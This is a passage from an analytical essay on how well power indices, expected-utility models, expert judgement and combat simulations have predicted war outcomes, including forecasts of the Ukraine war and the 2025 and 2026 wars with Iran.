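All these researchers found that adding up a state's resources predicts the winner poorly. Resources matter in all their accounts, but some states get much more fighting power from them than others. The researchers disagree about why, with Biddle emphasising tactics, Beckley wealth, and others the relationship between rulers and their armies. These explanations overlap, because a rich state with a secure government can more easily train its officers to use initiative.

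Nobody can rank the measures by comparing the published results, because the studies examine different things. Carroll and Kenkel predict disputes of all kinds, Beckley looks at disputes and wars involving great powers, and Biddle and Long explain losses in battles. A measure could do well on one of these and badly on another.

Results can also depend on how a researcher arranges the data. *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter, uses the capability index to study which states start conflicts. Stronger states appear more aggressive when the data record who started each conflict, but unequal pairs of states appear more peaceful when the data record only whether the two fought. The chapter treats these results as contradictory, and each supports a different theory of war. Both could be true if unequal pairs rarely fight but the stronger state usually starts the conflicts that do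 occur. In both analyses, the effect of power was statistically significant but negligible in practice.

The rival measures of power also correlate strongly with each other, according to the chapter. So if an AI adviser consults three indices and the same side ranks higher on all of them, that is much weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be. The indices probably count many of the same people, factories and weapons.

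### Predicting decisions instead of battles

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, an American political scientist, used measures of power to predict what governments would decide. In *The War Trap* (1981), he argued that a leader starts a war only if the expected gain is greater than the expected loss. If *p* is the chance of winning, the expected utility of a war is:

Expected utility = *p* × (value of winning) − (1 − *p*) × (cost of losing)

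Bueno de Mesquita estimated *p* from the two states' capability scores, and estimated what each had to gain or lose from how closely their alliances matched. If Russia and Japan each stood to gain or lose 100 points in 1904, and Russia had two-thirds of their combined power, Russia's expected utility would have been 67 − 33, or about +33, and Japan's about −33. By this calculation Japan should not have attacked, but it did. He dealt with such cases by reducing a state's power the farther it fought from home. If distance had cut Russia's power in Manchuria below Japan's, Japan's expected utility would have been positive.

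When he applied the theory to conflicts since 1816, he found that most of the states that started them had a positive expected utility. This was a retrodiction. The theory rules out attacks by states that expect to be worse off for attacking, but many states with a positive expected utility never attack. It also doesn't predict who will win, because it takes the chance of winning from the capability scores, so their errors carry over.

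His later model forecasts political decisions, such as whether a government will accept a peace deal. Experts list everyone with influence over the decision and estimate what each person wants, how much power they have and how much they care. The model gives more weight to people who have more power and care more, then simulates rounds of bargaining in which everyone on the list puts pressure on the others. Its forecast is the position they end up with.

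Bueno de Mesquita has claimed the model is right about 90% of the time. The usual source for this figure is a declassified article by Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst. Feder also reported that the model was exactly right about twice as often as the analysts who supplied its inputs. If so, the calculation added something to what the experts already knew.

Critics object that few outsiders can check this record. Bueno de Mesquita made many of the forecasts for the CIA or for private clients, who did not publish them. Without the full list, outsiders cannot tell how difficult the questions were, how precisely he worded the answers or whether any failures were left out.

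Some of his forecasts were public, including one from 1984 that named Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani as Iran's leaders after Ayatollah Khomeini. When Khomeini died in 1989, Khamenei succeeded him as supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president. The forecast was difficult and correct, but it concerned a struggle within one government, so it is not evidence that the model can predict who will win a war.

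## How well did governments and experts foresee the wars in Ukraine and Iran?

Bueno de Mesquita's model started from experts' estimates, and governments deciding whether to fight still rely mainly on people. An AI adviser can therefore be worth having even if it is sometimes wrong, but it has to predict better than the officers, intelligence analysts and scholars a president would otherwise ask. Many of them made predictions before the recent wars in Ukraine and Iran.

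### Kyiv in three days

American and British intelligence agencies warned from late 2021 that Russia might invade Ukraine, but some outside analysts doubted it. Renz (2023), in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, notes that until January 2022 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought a full invasion was unlikely because it would do Russia too much harm. Russia invaded on 24 February.

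Officials were much less accurate about what would happen next. *The Russia-Ukraine War* (Cohen and O'Brien, 2024), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, collects predictions by officials and others. Two weeks before the invasion, the press reported that General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. In May 2022 Senator Angus King complained to the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency that officials had told senators Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks. The agency's head replied that the agencies had done a great job of predicting the invasion, which was true but did not address their forecasts of how the war would go.

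The Ukrainians held Kyiv, and the Russians withdrew from around it after a few weeks. Later that year Ukraine recovered the city of Kherson and much of the area around Kharkiv. The war was still going on in 2026, when CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* described Ukrainian drones and long-range missiles striking Moscow and St Petersburg.

Cohen and O'Brien read 181 pieces of research and commentary, mostly from think tanks and major news outlets, and found that specialists on the Russian military nearly all agreed. The Economist suggested on 29 January 2022 that Russia could drive to Kyiv perhaps as easily as American forces had reached Baghdad in 2003. On 10 February, NBC News published the view that the conflict could be "basically over in a day or so".

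This agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because between 10 and 20 analysts dominated the discussion. Cohen and O'Brien add that these analysts had similar backgrounds and constantly cited one another with approval (conclusions reprinted in NIPP's *Documentation*, 2024).

Many of the forecasts also described what Russia *could* do but included no estimate of how likely it was. The retreat from Kyiv doesn't strictly refute these forecasts, and nobody can calculate a Brier score for them without probabilities.

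### Counting tanks and aircraft

The military historian Hew Strachan, who wrote the foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's study, blames part of the error on the habit of starting with published counts of troops and equipment. The usual source was the *Military Balance*, a yearbook from a London institute. The foreword gives these figures:

| | Russia | Ukraine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active troops | 900,000 | 209,000 | 4.3 to 1 |
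| Reservists | 2,000,000 | 900,000 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Combat aircraft | 1,857 | 160 | 11.6 to 1 |
| Russian troops near the border, against Ukraine's active troops | 175,000 | 209,000 | 0.8 to 1 |

An analyst who used the first row would have put Russia well above the three-to-one rule. But the force Russia had gathered by the end of December 2021 was smaller than Ukraine's standing army. In the battles Helmbold and Khan studied, attackers with between two-thirds and one and a half times the defender's numbers won 58% of the time. This is only a rough guide to Ukraine, because the figure comes from single battles and neither side had all its troops in one place. Still, the comparison, which anyone could have made before the invasion, gave no reason to be almost certain of a Russian victory.

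Russia's advantage in aircraft mattered less than analysts expected because its air force failed to suppress Ukraine's air defences. Cohen and O'Brien also found that analysts had written little about the Russian military's logistics and almost nothing about its corruption. One of the few reports that treated corruption as a weakness was also one of the few that strongly doubted Russia would succeed.

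Analysts knew even less about the defenders, although Western soldiers had been training Ukrainian troops since 2014 and had seen them improve. The British trainers sent reports home, but according to Strachan, officials filed them as records of defence cooperation rather than using them to judge how well Ukraine would fight.

Cohen and O'Brien argue that this pessimism did harm, because Ukraine's friends held back weapons that they expected Russia to capture or make irrelevant within days. Renz says this is possible but hard to verify in hindsight.

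### The specialists' defence

Cohen and O'Brien criticised the specialists in articles soon after the invasion. Renz, who studies the Russian armed forces herself, replied that they were blaming the wrong people. She writes that the expectation of a quick Russian victory was "far from a consensus view" among specialists, several of whom had warned about Russian logistics, command and morale, and about Ukrainian resistance. In her account, politicians and pundits created the image of an unstoppable Russian army, having paid the army little attention until Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and then exaggerated its strength.

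Both sides of this argument can quote Michael Kofman, one of the best-known specialists. Renz cites his warnings that Russia had poor chances of lasting political gains and that nobody could easily predict how the war would end after the first move. Strachan cites an article Kofman wrote with Jeffrey Edmonds just before the invasion, arguing that Ukraine was too vast for its inferior force to defend effectively. These positions are compatible, since an army can win the opening campaign and fail later, but Russia failed in the opening campaign, where Kofman had expected it to be strong.

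Two months into the war in Ukraine, Edmonds (2022) argued in *Start with the Political* that Russia was struggling partly because Putin had assumed Ukraine would hardly resist and had kept the plan secret from many of the people who would carry it out. Russian staffs had little time to prepare, and many soldiers did not know they were going to war. Edmonds concluded that this was not the war Russia had planned and trained for, although he also acknowledged poor command, a timid air force and weak basic skills.

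Cohen and O'Brien reply that Putin's interference did not cause the supply problems or leave armoured columns open to ambush by light infantry. Even if Edmonds is right about the causes, his explanation doesn't vindicate the forecast, because a government needs to know how an army is likely to perform under its actual leaders rather than how it could perform under good ones. Joshua Epstein made a similar defence of his Gulf War estimate when he said that the Iraqis had not resisted.

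Some people were closer to the truth. The Weekly Sift's *Phillips O'Brien's "War and Power"* (2026) quotes a January 2022 article in which O'Brien wrote that attacking Ukraine would strain the Russian military more than anything since the Cold War. Two retired American generals, Ben Hodges and Mark Hertling, were much more optimistic about Ukraine than most analysts.

This does not show that governments should have listened to these three, because when opinions differ, somebody will usually turn out to be right, and critics can pick that person out afterwards. O'Brien's forecast would also have fitted a costly Russian victory, so it was easier to get right than it looks. A fair comparison would need many earlier forecasts by the generals, by O'Brien and by the specialists they disagreed with.

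How accurate the specialists were also depends on when their predictions are judged. In The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024), the political scientist Peter Rutland pointed out that Russia still held 18% of Ukraine. He thought future historians would call that a Russian victory if the war ended then. A prediction that Russia would eventually gain territory may still prove correct, even though the prediction that Kyiv would fall within days was wrong.

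Rutland also cites another political scientist, Richard Ned Lebow, who found that countries that started wars since 1945 lost 80% of them. Used as a base rate, this would have given Russia about an 80% chance of losing. That is a more cautious starting point for a forecast than a count of tanks, although it depends on what Lebow counted as losing.

The failed forecasts of 2022 don't seem to have made experts much less confident. In January 2023 *Foreign Affairs* asked 73 of them whether Ukraine would eventually have to give up territory. Their answers varied widely, yet 44 rated their confidence at seven out of ten or higher, and only 15 at four or lower.

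### The wider war that didn't come in 2025

Many experts on Iran had made a different kind of error, warning for years that an attack on the country would set off a much larger war. In June 2025 Israel attacked, and the United States joined on the tenth day by bombing nuclear sites. The fighting ended after twelve days.

Fathollah-Nejad (2025), in *The 12 Days of War That Didn’t Ignite the Middle East*, listed the predictions that failed. Iran did not close the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which Gulf states export much of their oil. Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, stayed out of the war, as did Russia and China. Oil prices remained fairly stable. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and about 1,100 drones at Israel, killing 31 people, but its only attack on American forces was a pre-announced strike on a headquarters in Qatar.

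Fathollah-Nejad warned that the next war might come closer to spreading across the region if Iran rebuilt its forces and took more risks.

### The war that began in February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior commanders. According to Azizi and van Veen (2026), in *America and Israel against Iran*, a report for the Dutch institute Clingendael, Israel had expected to win quickly, with the deaths of Iran's leaders leading to protests and a change of government. The CIA considered Israel's analysis "farcical". President Trump nevertheless expected that overwhelming force, or the threat of it, would quickly make Iran give in. Azizi and van Veen think the recent American operation against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had encouraged him.

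Others shared the CIA's doubts. *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*, by Ewers and Tabatabai, reports that American planners had tested scenarios for war with Iran for decades, and had always included the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Analysts had also expected the government to survive the loss of its leaders, and any group that did take over to be more hard-line. If Trump instead expected a repeat of June 2025, as Ewers and Tabatabai suggest he may have, he gave one recent success more weight than decades of planning.

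Investors also seem to have expected a short war. American share prices fell only modestly at first, as they had after the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, had said the Iraq war could last "six days, six weeks", and that he doubted it would last six months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors priced in a 6-week Iraq War, but it lasted 8 years*). Share prices are indirect evidence, however, because investors were estimating company profits, which a long war need not reduce by much.

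Iran did not collapse. Within ten days it had named Khamenei's son supreme leader, fired on Israel and all six Gulf Arab states, and restricted shipping through the strait. Oil briefly reached $120 a barrel. On 9 March Israel's chief of staff told his commanders that the war would "take a long time yet".

A ceasefire began on 8 April. Talks in Pakistan produced no settlement, the United States started blockading Iranian ports on 14 April, and Iran then closed the strait completely. In June the two governments signed a memorandum meant to end the war. Euronews' *Iran declares victory and Israel holds its ground* (2026) reported Iran's claim of victory on 15 June. Less than two weeks later, the two countries had to agree again to stop attacking each other, according to Iran Herald's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Officials Say*. That agreement did not last either, and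 in July the Iranian authorities said that American forces had attacked 95 places in ten days.

CBS News' *Iran War Updates* reported that by the autumn the United States was reducing its forces in the region while indirect talks continued. On 1 December Trump said he no longer needed an agreement, while Iranian officials said they had plans to break the blockade, according to Ya Libnan's *Iran vows to break stalemate* (2026). On 7 December ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that talks had stalled and that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring. After more than nine months, the war had no settled outcome.

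### The same predictions, scored twice

Several predictions that had looked foolish after June 2025 came true in 2026.

| Predicted result of attacking Iran | June 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran closes the Strait of Hormuz | No | Yes, at first only to some countries' ships |
| Iran attacks American bases across the region | One announced strike, in Qatar | Strikes on all six Gulf Arab states on the first day |
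| Oil prices soar | No | Yes, up to $120 a barrel |
| Iran's allies in the region join the war | No | Yes, but less forcefully than experts expected |
| Russia or China fights for Iran | No | No |

An expert who had warned for years that war would close the Strait of Hormuz was wrong in 2025 and right in 2026. Nobody can judge such an expert's record if the warnings gave no date, probability or description of the attack that would trigger the closure. A forecast of a 50% chance of closure in any large attack would have matched the result of one closure in two wars, but two wars are far too few to test its accuracy.

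Ewers and Tabatabai list the experts' mistakes as well as their successes, which makes their account more convincing. Experts had thought Iran would close the strait only as a last resort, because it needed to export its own oil. Instead, Iran kept its own cargo moving and charged some other ships a toll. Experts had also expected Iran to spare Gulf states that stayed out of the war, such as Oman, so they underestimated the danger to those states. They overestimated the danger from Iran's allies.

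Explanations can also change with the result. In October 2025 Fathollah-Nejad attributed Iran's restraint to the weakness of its allies and its leaders' fear of a war they might not survive. By July 2026 Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) was describing the same restraint as a deliberate strategy to save options for later and learn how American and Israeli missile defences worked. Both explanations may be partly true, but the second came after Iran had escalated and would have been much harder to defend before then.

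### Military results and political aims

The opening attack succeeded militarily. It included about 900 strikes in 12 hours and killed the people it targeted. By late April, Iran estimated the damage to its military and civilian infrastructure at $270 billion, and about 1,700 Iranian civilians had died. A forecast that American and Israeli aircraft would control the sky over Iran would also have been right.

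Trump went further and said the campaign had "obliterated" Iran's missile force. Chatham House notes that Iran was still able to strike Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, Iraq and Jordan in July. There is no reliable public estimate of how many missiles Iran had left, so outsiders can tell that the claim was exaggerated but not by how much.

The political aims were further from being achieved. Iran's government had not fallen, and Chatham House found that Iran's negotiating position was much the same as before the war. Iran still insisted on enriching uranium and keeping its missiles, and it now also demanded control of the Strait of Hormuz. An adviser who had estimated only the chance of destroying targets would have looked accurate but left out most of what Trump wanted to know.

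These assessments date from April and July and come from critics of the war, including Azizi and van Veen, who call it reckless and illegitimate. Iran's economy was deteriorating, and its government could still fall or make concessions that would change the overall verdict on the war, but the quick victory that was expected has not happened.

### How often are officials right when they are sure?

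Experts underestimated Ukraine and overestimated the danger of attacking Iran in 2025, and leaders underestimated that danger in 2026. Being less certain would have helped each time, but always being more pessimistic would not have corrected all three errors.

Famous cases can't show how common such overconfidence is, because people remember the failures. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* provides better evidence, since Friedman scored every answer from the 1,894 officials he surveyed. He ran 19 sessions between 2015 and 2023, at military colleges in Canada, Norway and the United States and at NATO's college. About three-quarters of the officials were serving military personnel. More than 90% of most classes took part, so the results don't depend on who chose to volunteer.

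Each official judged 30 to 40 statements, estimating the chance that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Another, which Friedman could score only later, was that Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. The officials made 63,130 judgements in total.

The officials' 90% judgements were correct only 57% of the time. When they gave a statement a 0% or 100% chance, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so these answers earned a worse Brier score than saying 50% each time would have. Officials who used words instead of numbers did no better, as 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

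Friedman also found that the wording of a question affected the answer. He asked some officials for the chance that the Islamist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%, because people tended to believe whichever statement they saw. An official who asks only "How likely is Kyiv to fall?" may therefore get a higher estimate than one who also asks how likely it is to hold.

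About two minutes of training helped. Officials who read about how overconfident earlier groups had been got an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not read it. Nearly all of the improvement came from less extreme answers. The trained group still scored worse than 0.25.

Forecasts that analysts make as part of their job can be better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were too cautious, because their predictions came true more reliably than their stated probabilities implied. Two smaller studies of American intelligence forecasts found a mixture of overconfidence and underconfidence. For an AI adviser, beating the officials in Friedman's survey would be an easy test, and beating the Canadian analysts would be a much harder one.

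## Why do predictions of war outcomes fail?

Combat models, measures of national power and expert judgement have all produced badly wrong forecasts, so the faults of any one method can't fully explain the failures. Analysts could fix some of the causes with better data or more computing, but others come from how wars start, how opponents behave and how few wars there have been.

### Small errors can reverse the winner

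Suppose an army of 100,000 fights an army of 90,000 to the end. Under the square law, if the soldiers on both sides are equally good, the larger army wins and has about 43,600 soldiers left:

√(100,000² − 90,000²) ≈ 43,600

If the smaller army's soldiers are really 25% more effective, the smaller army wins with 10,000 soldiers left, even though the larger army appeared to be heading for a comfortable victory.

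| Smaller army's advantage in effectiveness | Winner | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| None | Larger army | 43,600 |
| 10% | Larger army | 33,000 |
| 20% | Larger army | 16,700 |
| 25% | Smaller army | 10,000 |
| 30% | Smaller army | 20,200 |

The winner changes when an army's advantage in effectiveness reaches about 23%, and nobody can measure effectiveness precisely enough to be sure whether an army is above or below that threshold. Martin Marietta Energy Systems (1991), a contractor at the Oak Ridge research site, told the Pentagon that no reliable empirical method of measuring troop quality existed. Even for Kursk, decades after the battle, the Dupuy Institute used two values for German effectiveness that differed by 20%.

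A computer simulation can show how much this uncertainty matters. If planners think the smaller army's advantage could be anything from zero to 40%, with every value equally likely, the larger army wins in about 59% of runs. This forecast reflects the planners' uncertainty, which a prediction of victory with 43,600 survivors leaves out. Making it more certain would require better information about the troops, not more computing power.

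### When reinforcements make a side lose

In the square law, extra soldiers always help. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa, 1991), a report for the research organisation RAND, used a simple combat model to show that adding strength to one side can make its result worse. This happened because the model's rules had simulated commanders send reinforcements depending on how the battle was going.

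An invented example shows how this can happen. A commander faces 1,200 enemy soldiers who fight as well as his own, and each side loses one soldier a day for every ten on the other side. Every evening he counts his soldiers. If he has fewer than 900, he sends for 500 reserves, who arrive two mornings later. If he has fewer than 700, he retreats.

| Soldiers at the start | First evening | Second evening | Third evening | Result |
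|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 880, sends for reserves | 770 | 1,169, after reserves arrive | Wins |
| 1,025 | 905 | 795, sends for reserves | 695 | Retreats |
| 1,040 | 920 | 810, sends for reserves | 710 | Reserves arrive next morning and he wins |

With 1,025 soldiers, the commander still has just over 900 on the first evening, so he calls for reserves a day later than he would have with 1,000. He retreats the night before they arrive. With 15 more soldiers, he would have held out until morning.

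Dewar and colleagues found that such reversals can be widespread. They linked the reversals to mathematical chaos, in which tiny differences at the start can lead to very different results, and showed that larger, more complex models can also be affected. *Convergence, oscillations, and chaos in a discrete model of combat* (2002) found that chaos was also possible in another model, which includes a rule for when the defender withdraws.

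These findings weaken a common defence of combat models. According to *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, a 1997 journal article, few modellers claim to predict results exactly, but many say their models can show which of two weapons or forces is better. A model can't do that reliably if making one side stronger sometimes worsens that side's result. A staff that uses such a model to compare two plans may reject the better one because of a threshold in the software.

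Adding chance to the model may help. If daily losses vary, the commander with 1,025 soldiers will sometimes have fewer than 900 left on the first evening and send for help in time, so the average result should change more smoothly. But *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* (Lucas, 1997) showed that the effect can depend heavily on where and how much randomness modellers add. More computing would at least let a staff run each plan thousands of times with slightly different starting numbers and see whether the result keeps changing.

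All this evidence is about models. Real battles may be less erratic, because a real commander with 905 soldiers might see the danger and send for reserves anyway.

### The base of sand

A combat model also needs numbers for how deadly weapons are, how fast armies advance and when they give up. In *Models, Data, and War*, Stockfisch (1975) examined where the American armed forces got these numbers. Many models gave each type of weapon a firepower score and added up the scores to compare forces. The scores relied partly on laboratory estimates of what shells and bullets do to their targets. Stockfisch found major uncertainties in those estimates and almost no reliable data from realistic field tests. And no one knew enough about war to say how much a howitzer should count compared with a tank or an aircraft.

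He also found that one organisation might use the untested results of another's model as data in its own. A later analyst could easily mistake these guesses for measurements.

Five years later the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, reached similar conclusions after reviewing more than 900 technical reports and articles. GAO's *Models, Data, And War* (1980) reported that the speeds at which simulated armies advanced had little traceable connection with history. NATO countries used speeds that differed by a factor of three to five, as did organisations within the same country. If one office assumes that an army advances 10 kilometres a day and another assumes 40, the first will expect it to cover 100 kilometres in ten days and the second in less than three. They may then disagree about whether reserves can arrive in time to stop it.

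GAO also cited research showing that the choice between two weapons could reverse when analysts switched to an equally likely terrain or scenario. A study that used only one terrain or scenario could therefore recommend the wrong weapon even if its calculations were correct.

More data won't help if analysts measure the wrong thing. In the Second World War, Britain put anti-aircraft guns on some merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The guns protected ships mainly by spoiling the pilots' aim. Of the ships that were attacked, 10% of those with guns sank, compared with 25% of those without. But the guns shot down only about 4% of the attacking aircraft, which made them look like a waste. A model that counted only destroyed aircraft would have left out their main benefit.

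Mistaken assumptions could also influence national strategy. GAO quoted Alain Enthoven, a former Pentagon official, on the 1950s belief that the Soviet Union had 160 to 175 divisions. Western officials assumed that each was roughly equal to a NATO division, which gave the Soviet side an apparent advantage of nearly ten to one. Defending Europe without nuclear weapons seemed hopeless, so the United States planned to use them early. Enthoven said the true balance turned out to be very different.

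Davis and Blumenthal (1991), two experienced modellers, wrote the best-known critique of combat modelling, *The Base of Sand Problem*. They warned that the Pentagon was becoming more dependent on combat models while paying too little attention to whether they were right. They found that organisations often accepted a new model because it produced the same results as the old one faster, or because its results matched the most senior officer's impressions.

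Some war games used models that gave too little weight to surprise, speed and attacks from the side, so they taught officers that an attack fails without a large numerical advantage. When NATO asked in 1989 how few divisions it could safely keep, analysts' answers ranged from 15 to 45. In November 1990, when the United States was considering an attack on Iraqi forces, most analysts were using models that dealt almost entirely with American defence.

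Davis and Blumenthal thought models had some use. They wrote that the results of past battles start to make sense when a model accounts for terrain, preparation and troop quality. But planners may not know the values of those factors before a battle, so models are sometimes better at describing past battles than predicting future ones.

### What has changed since 1991

*Combat Modeling Issues*, a later paper by Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver for the US National Academies, argued that attacks on Lanchester's equations largely missed the point, because Pentagon simulations no longer used them with fixed coefficients and could change loss rates during a battle to reflect terrain, defences and tactics. But the paper also reported a consensus among specialists that the Pentagon's models of large campaigns were "severely flawed". In the 1980s, modellers had developed ways to simulate commanders' decisions,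 but many of those features had since disappeared from the models in use.

In 2010 Davis (2010), in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, still found that taking uncertainty seriously from the start went against common practice in organisations.

In 2017 Shawn Woodford wrote on the Dupuy Institute's blog that combat models still had the "base of sand" problem, meaning that they lacked a firm basis in evidence. He said that some simulations still used Lanchester's equations, while others multiplied results from weapons tests by factors based on judgement. In most cases, only the designers knew exactly what data a model used. Developers later told the institute that they had corrected the loss calculations in two of the models he named.

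Three US Army analysts replied in 2018 that military simulations followed strict Pentagon standards for validation. Christopher Lawrence asked to see the reports. By his count, analysts had validated only five combat models by 1997, and he found no new effort in the next eight years except his own institute's. He had not reviewed work done since 2009, and his institute has a rival model, so his doubts don't prove that the Army was wrong, but outsiders can't judge a validation without seeing the results.

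Better data could fix many of these faults. GAO hoped that the Army's planned National Training Center would provide such data, and Johnson later used mock battles at the Army's desert training centre to test the square law. Such exercises can measure how often tank crews find and hit their targets, but they are less informative about when soldiers stop fighting, because nobody there expects to be killed.

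### The wars that never happen

Better models would still have to learn from the wars that happened and, as Beckley argued, the most one-sided disputes rarely become wars. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, compares this to a poker game in which each player is dealt the same hand every round and everyone knows all the hands. Players who are sure to lose would stop betting. Governments likewise account for known differences in strength when they negotiate, and they usually go to war because of something that at least one of them doesn't know.

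Gartzke was explaining why wars start, but his argument also applies to forecasts of who wins. Suppose that in 80 of 100 disputes, one side is far stronger and would win a war 90% of the time, and that in the other 20 the sides are even. If every dispute led to war, an analyst who picked the stronger side, and guessed when the sides were even, would be right in 72 of the unequal wars and 10 of the even ones, or 82% overall. If the weaker side instead conceded in 70 of the unequal disputes, only 30 wars would be fought. The same method would be right in 9 of the 10 unequal wars and 10 of the 20 even ones, or 63% overall. Strength would look like a much worse predictor, even though it affected the outcome of each war as much as before.

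The ten weak states that fight may also be unusual. Some may have better troops than outsiders realise, or be willing to fight longer. Others may be overconfident, or face demands so severe that conceding would be as bad as losing. When a weak state refuses to concede, analysts should therefore ask what the estimate of its strength has left out.

Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, corrected a mistake in Gartzke's original example, which had seemed to show that half of all crises in which war was possible would end in war. With the example's numbers, the chance is at most 30%, and it depends on how costly each government expects a war to be. Outsiders can't measure those expectations well, so the theory is harder to test than Gartzke first thought. The correction doesn't change the point that states tend to make concessions when they know they are weak.

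More detailed records of past wars would not remove this bias, because the missing cases are disputes in which nobody fought. Studying disputes that stopped short of war, as Carroll and Kenkel did, helps only a little.

### Opponents who adapt

A forecast can also fail because the enemy expects the plan behind it. Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender can place his reserves in either area. The attacker's chances of success, again invented, are:

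| | Reserves in the north | Reserves in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in the north | 40% | 80% |
| Attack in the south | 60% | 30% |

A model that always keeps the defender's reserves in the south gives an attack in the north an 80% chance of success. That figure is correct only if the defender does keep them there. If he foresees the attack and moves them, the chance is 40%. The attacker can guarantee himself a chance of about 51%, whatever the defender does, by choosing at random where to attack, with a three-in-seven chance of going north.

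Many military models have relied on this kind of assumption. Davis and colleagues complained that analysts who used large campaign models such as TACWAR had to script how forces would move, and that the simulated forces did not adapt enough. Davis and Blumenthal found that major war games limited the speed of Soviet attacks to what Western officers considered realistic, although the Soviets planned to attack faster.

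Human players can provide some of the missing adaptation. Paul Olsen, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, built a model called IDAHEX in which people made the main decisions about manoeuvre. Critics said it was unsuitable for analysis because it could not run without human players. Olsen replied that the popular automatic models were unsuitable because they left manoeuvre out. Both had a point. An analyst can run an automatic model thousands of times, but people are more likely to do something the model's designer did not expect.

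More computing can help here, because a computer can try far more enemy responses than a staff has time to consider. But it can still miss a response that its model doesn't allow, such as the toll that Iran charged some ships in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026.

War aims can also change, as they did when Iran began to demand control of the strait during the same war. A forecaster could not have inferred such a change from more data on the two sides' forces at the start.

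### Few wars, of very unequal size

*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) uses a standard list of 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. That is about one every two years, so at the same rate the number would not double until almost 2200. Researchers can collect more details about these wars or give a language model more books about them, but neither adds a war to the list.

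With so few cases, even simple percentages are uncertain. If the side that attacked first had won 60% of 95 wars, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 70%. If only 15 of those wars resembled the one an analyst wanted to predict, and the first attacker had won 60% of those too, the interval would run from about 35% to 85%.

Forecasts of deaths have a further problem, because a few wars are far deadlier than the rest. The paper describes the larger wars with a power law, a formula in which the chance of a bigger war falls slowly as the size increases. Its estimate covers wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths and implies that:

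Chance of more than *x* deaths = (*x* / 7,061)^−0.53

| Battle deaths | Share of these wars that exceed it |
|---|---|
| 26,000 | 50% |
| 70,000 | 30% |
| 700,000 | 9% |
| 7 million | 3% |

Each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, the share of wars that kill at least that many people falls by only about 70%. If this pattern continued without limit, the average number of deaths per war would be infinite. The average of a sample tends to keep rising as the sample grows, because sooner or later it includes a war deadly enough to pull the average up sharply. The world's population limits how many people can die, so a finite average must exist, but 95 wars are far too few to estimate it well. If 94 wars killed an average of 50,000 soldiers each and one more killed 10 million, that one war would roughly triple the average.

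The average size of wars can also seem to follow a trend when it is only fluctuating. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) explains that these fluctuations can last for long periods when war sizes follow a power law. Going a few decades without a huge war may mean that the world has become more peaceful, or it may be luck.

A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by estimating the chance that deaths will exceed each of several thresholds, such as 10,000 and 100,000, instead of giving one expected number. A government can then see how likely a catastrophe is, although the forecast is no more precise.

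### What remains predictable

Very unequal battles are easier to predict because a small error can't change the winner. To beat an army of 100,000, an army of 30,000 has to be more than 11 times as effective under the square law, but only about 3.3 times as effective under the linear law. German troops in the First World War came close to that lower figure, averaging 3.15 times the effectiveness of Russian troops by Hartley and colleagues' measure. A three-to-one advantage in numbers may therefore be too small for a confident forecast, and attackers with more than that won only 74% of the battles Helmbold and Khan studied. The forecast is much safer if the larger side also has better troops and the ground doesn't favour its opponent.

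Logistics are more predictable than combat because much of the calculation is arithmetic. Suppose an army needs 2,000 tonnes of supplies a day, and each lorry carries 10 tonnes and takes two days for a round trip. Each lorry delivers an average of 5 tonnes a day, so the army needs 400 working lorries. If it advances until the round trip takes four days, it needs 800. An analyst who knows that it has only 500 can predict that it will have to slow down, find supplies locally or build up stocks first. The enemy may also destroy some of the lorries, which is harder to predict but would make the shortage worse. Analysts can't predict the winner from this kind of calculation, but they can rule out some plans. Cohen and O'Brien found that analysts paid too little attention to logistics before the invasion of Ukraine.

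Average losses over many engagements are also easier to predict than losses in one. If losses in single engagements typically vary by six percentage points, the average over 36 independent engagements will typically vary by only one point. Davis and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect that many small actions, such as ambushes and counterattacks, will average out into a simple pattern across a large campaign. But they warn that nobody knows exactly when this works, and that it fails if one side can consistently fire from beyond the other's range.

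Averaging doesn't remove an error that affects every engagement in the same direction. When the Dupuy Institute tested its model on 76 past engagements, it had to multiply the predicted losses by four for the First World War, and by 2.5 for both sides in battles involving armies that accepted very heavy losses, such as Japan's in the Second World War. A staff that took its average from the wrong kind of war could be wrong by similar factors, however many engagements it included. With a suitable average, it could plan hospital beds and replacements for a long campaign, but it could predict one brigade's losses for the next day much less accurately.

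## Can machine learning and language models forecast wars better?

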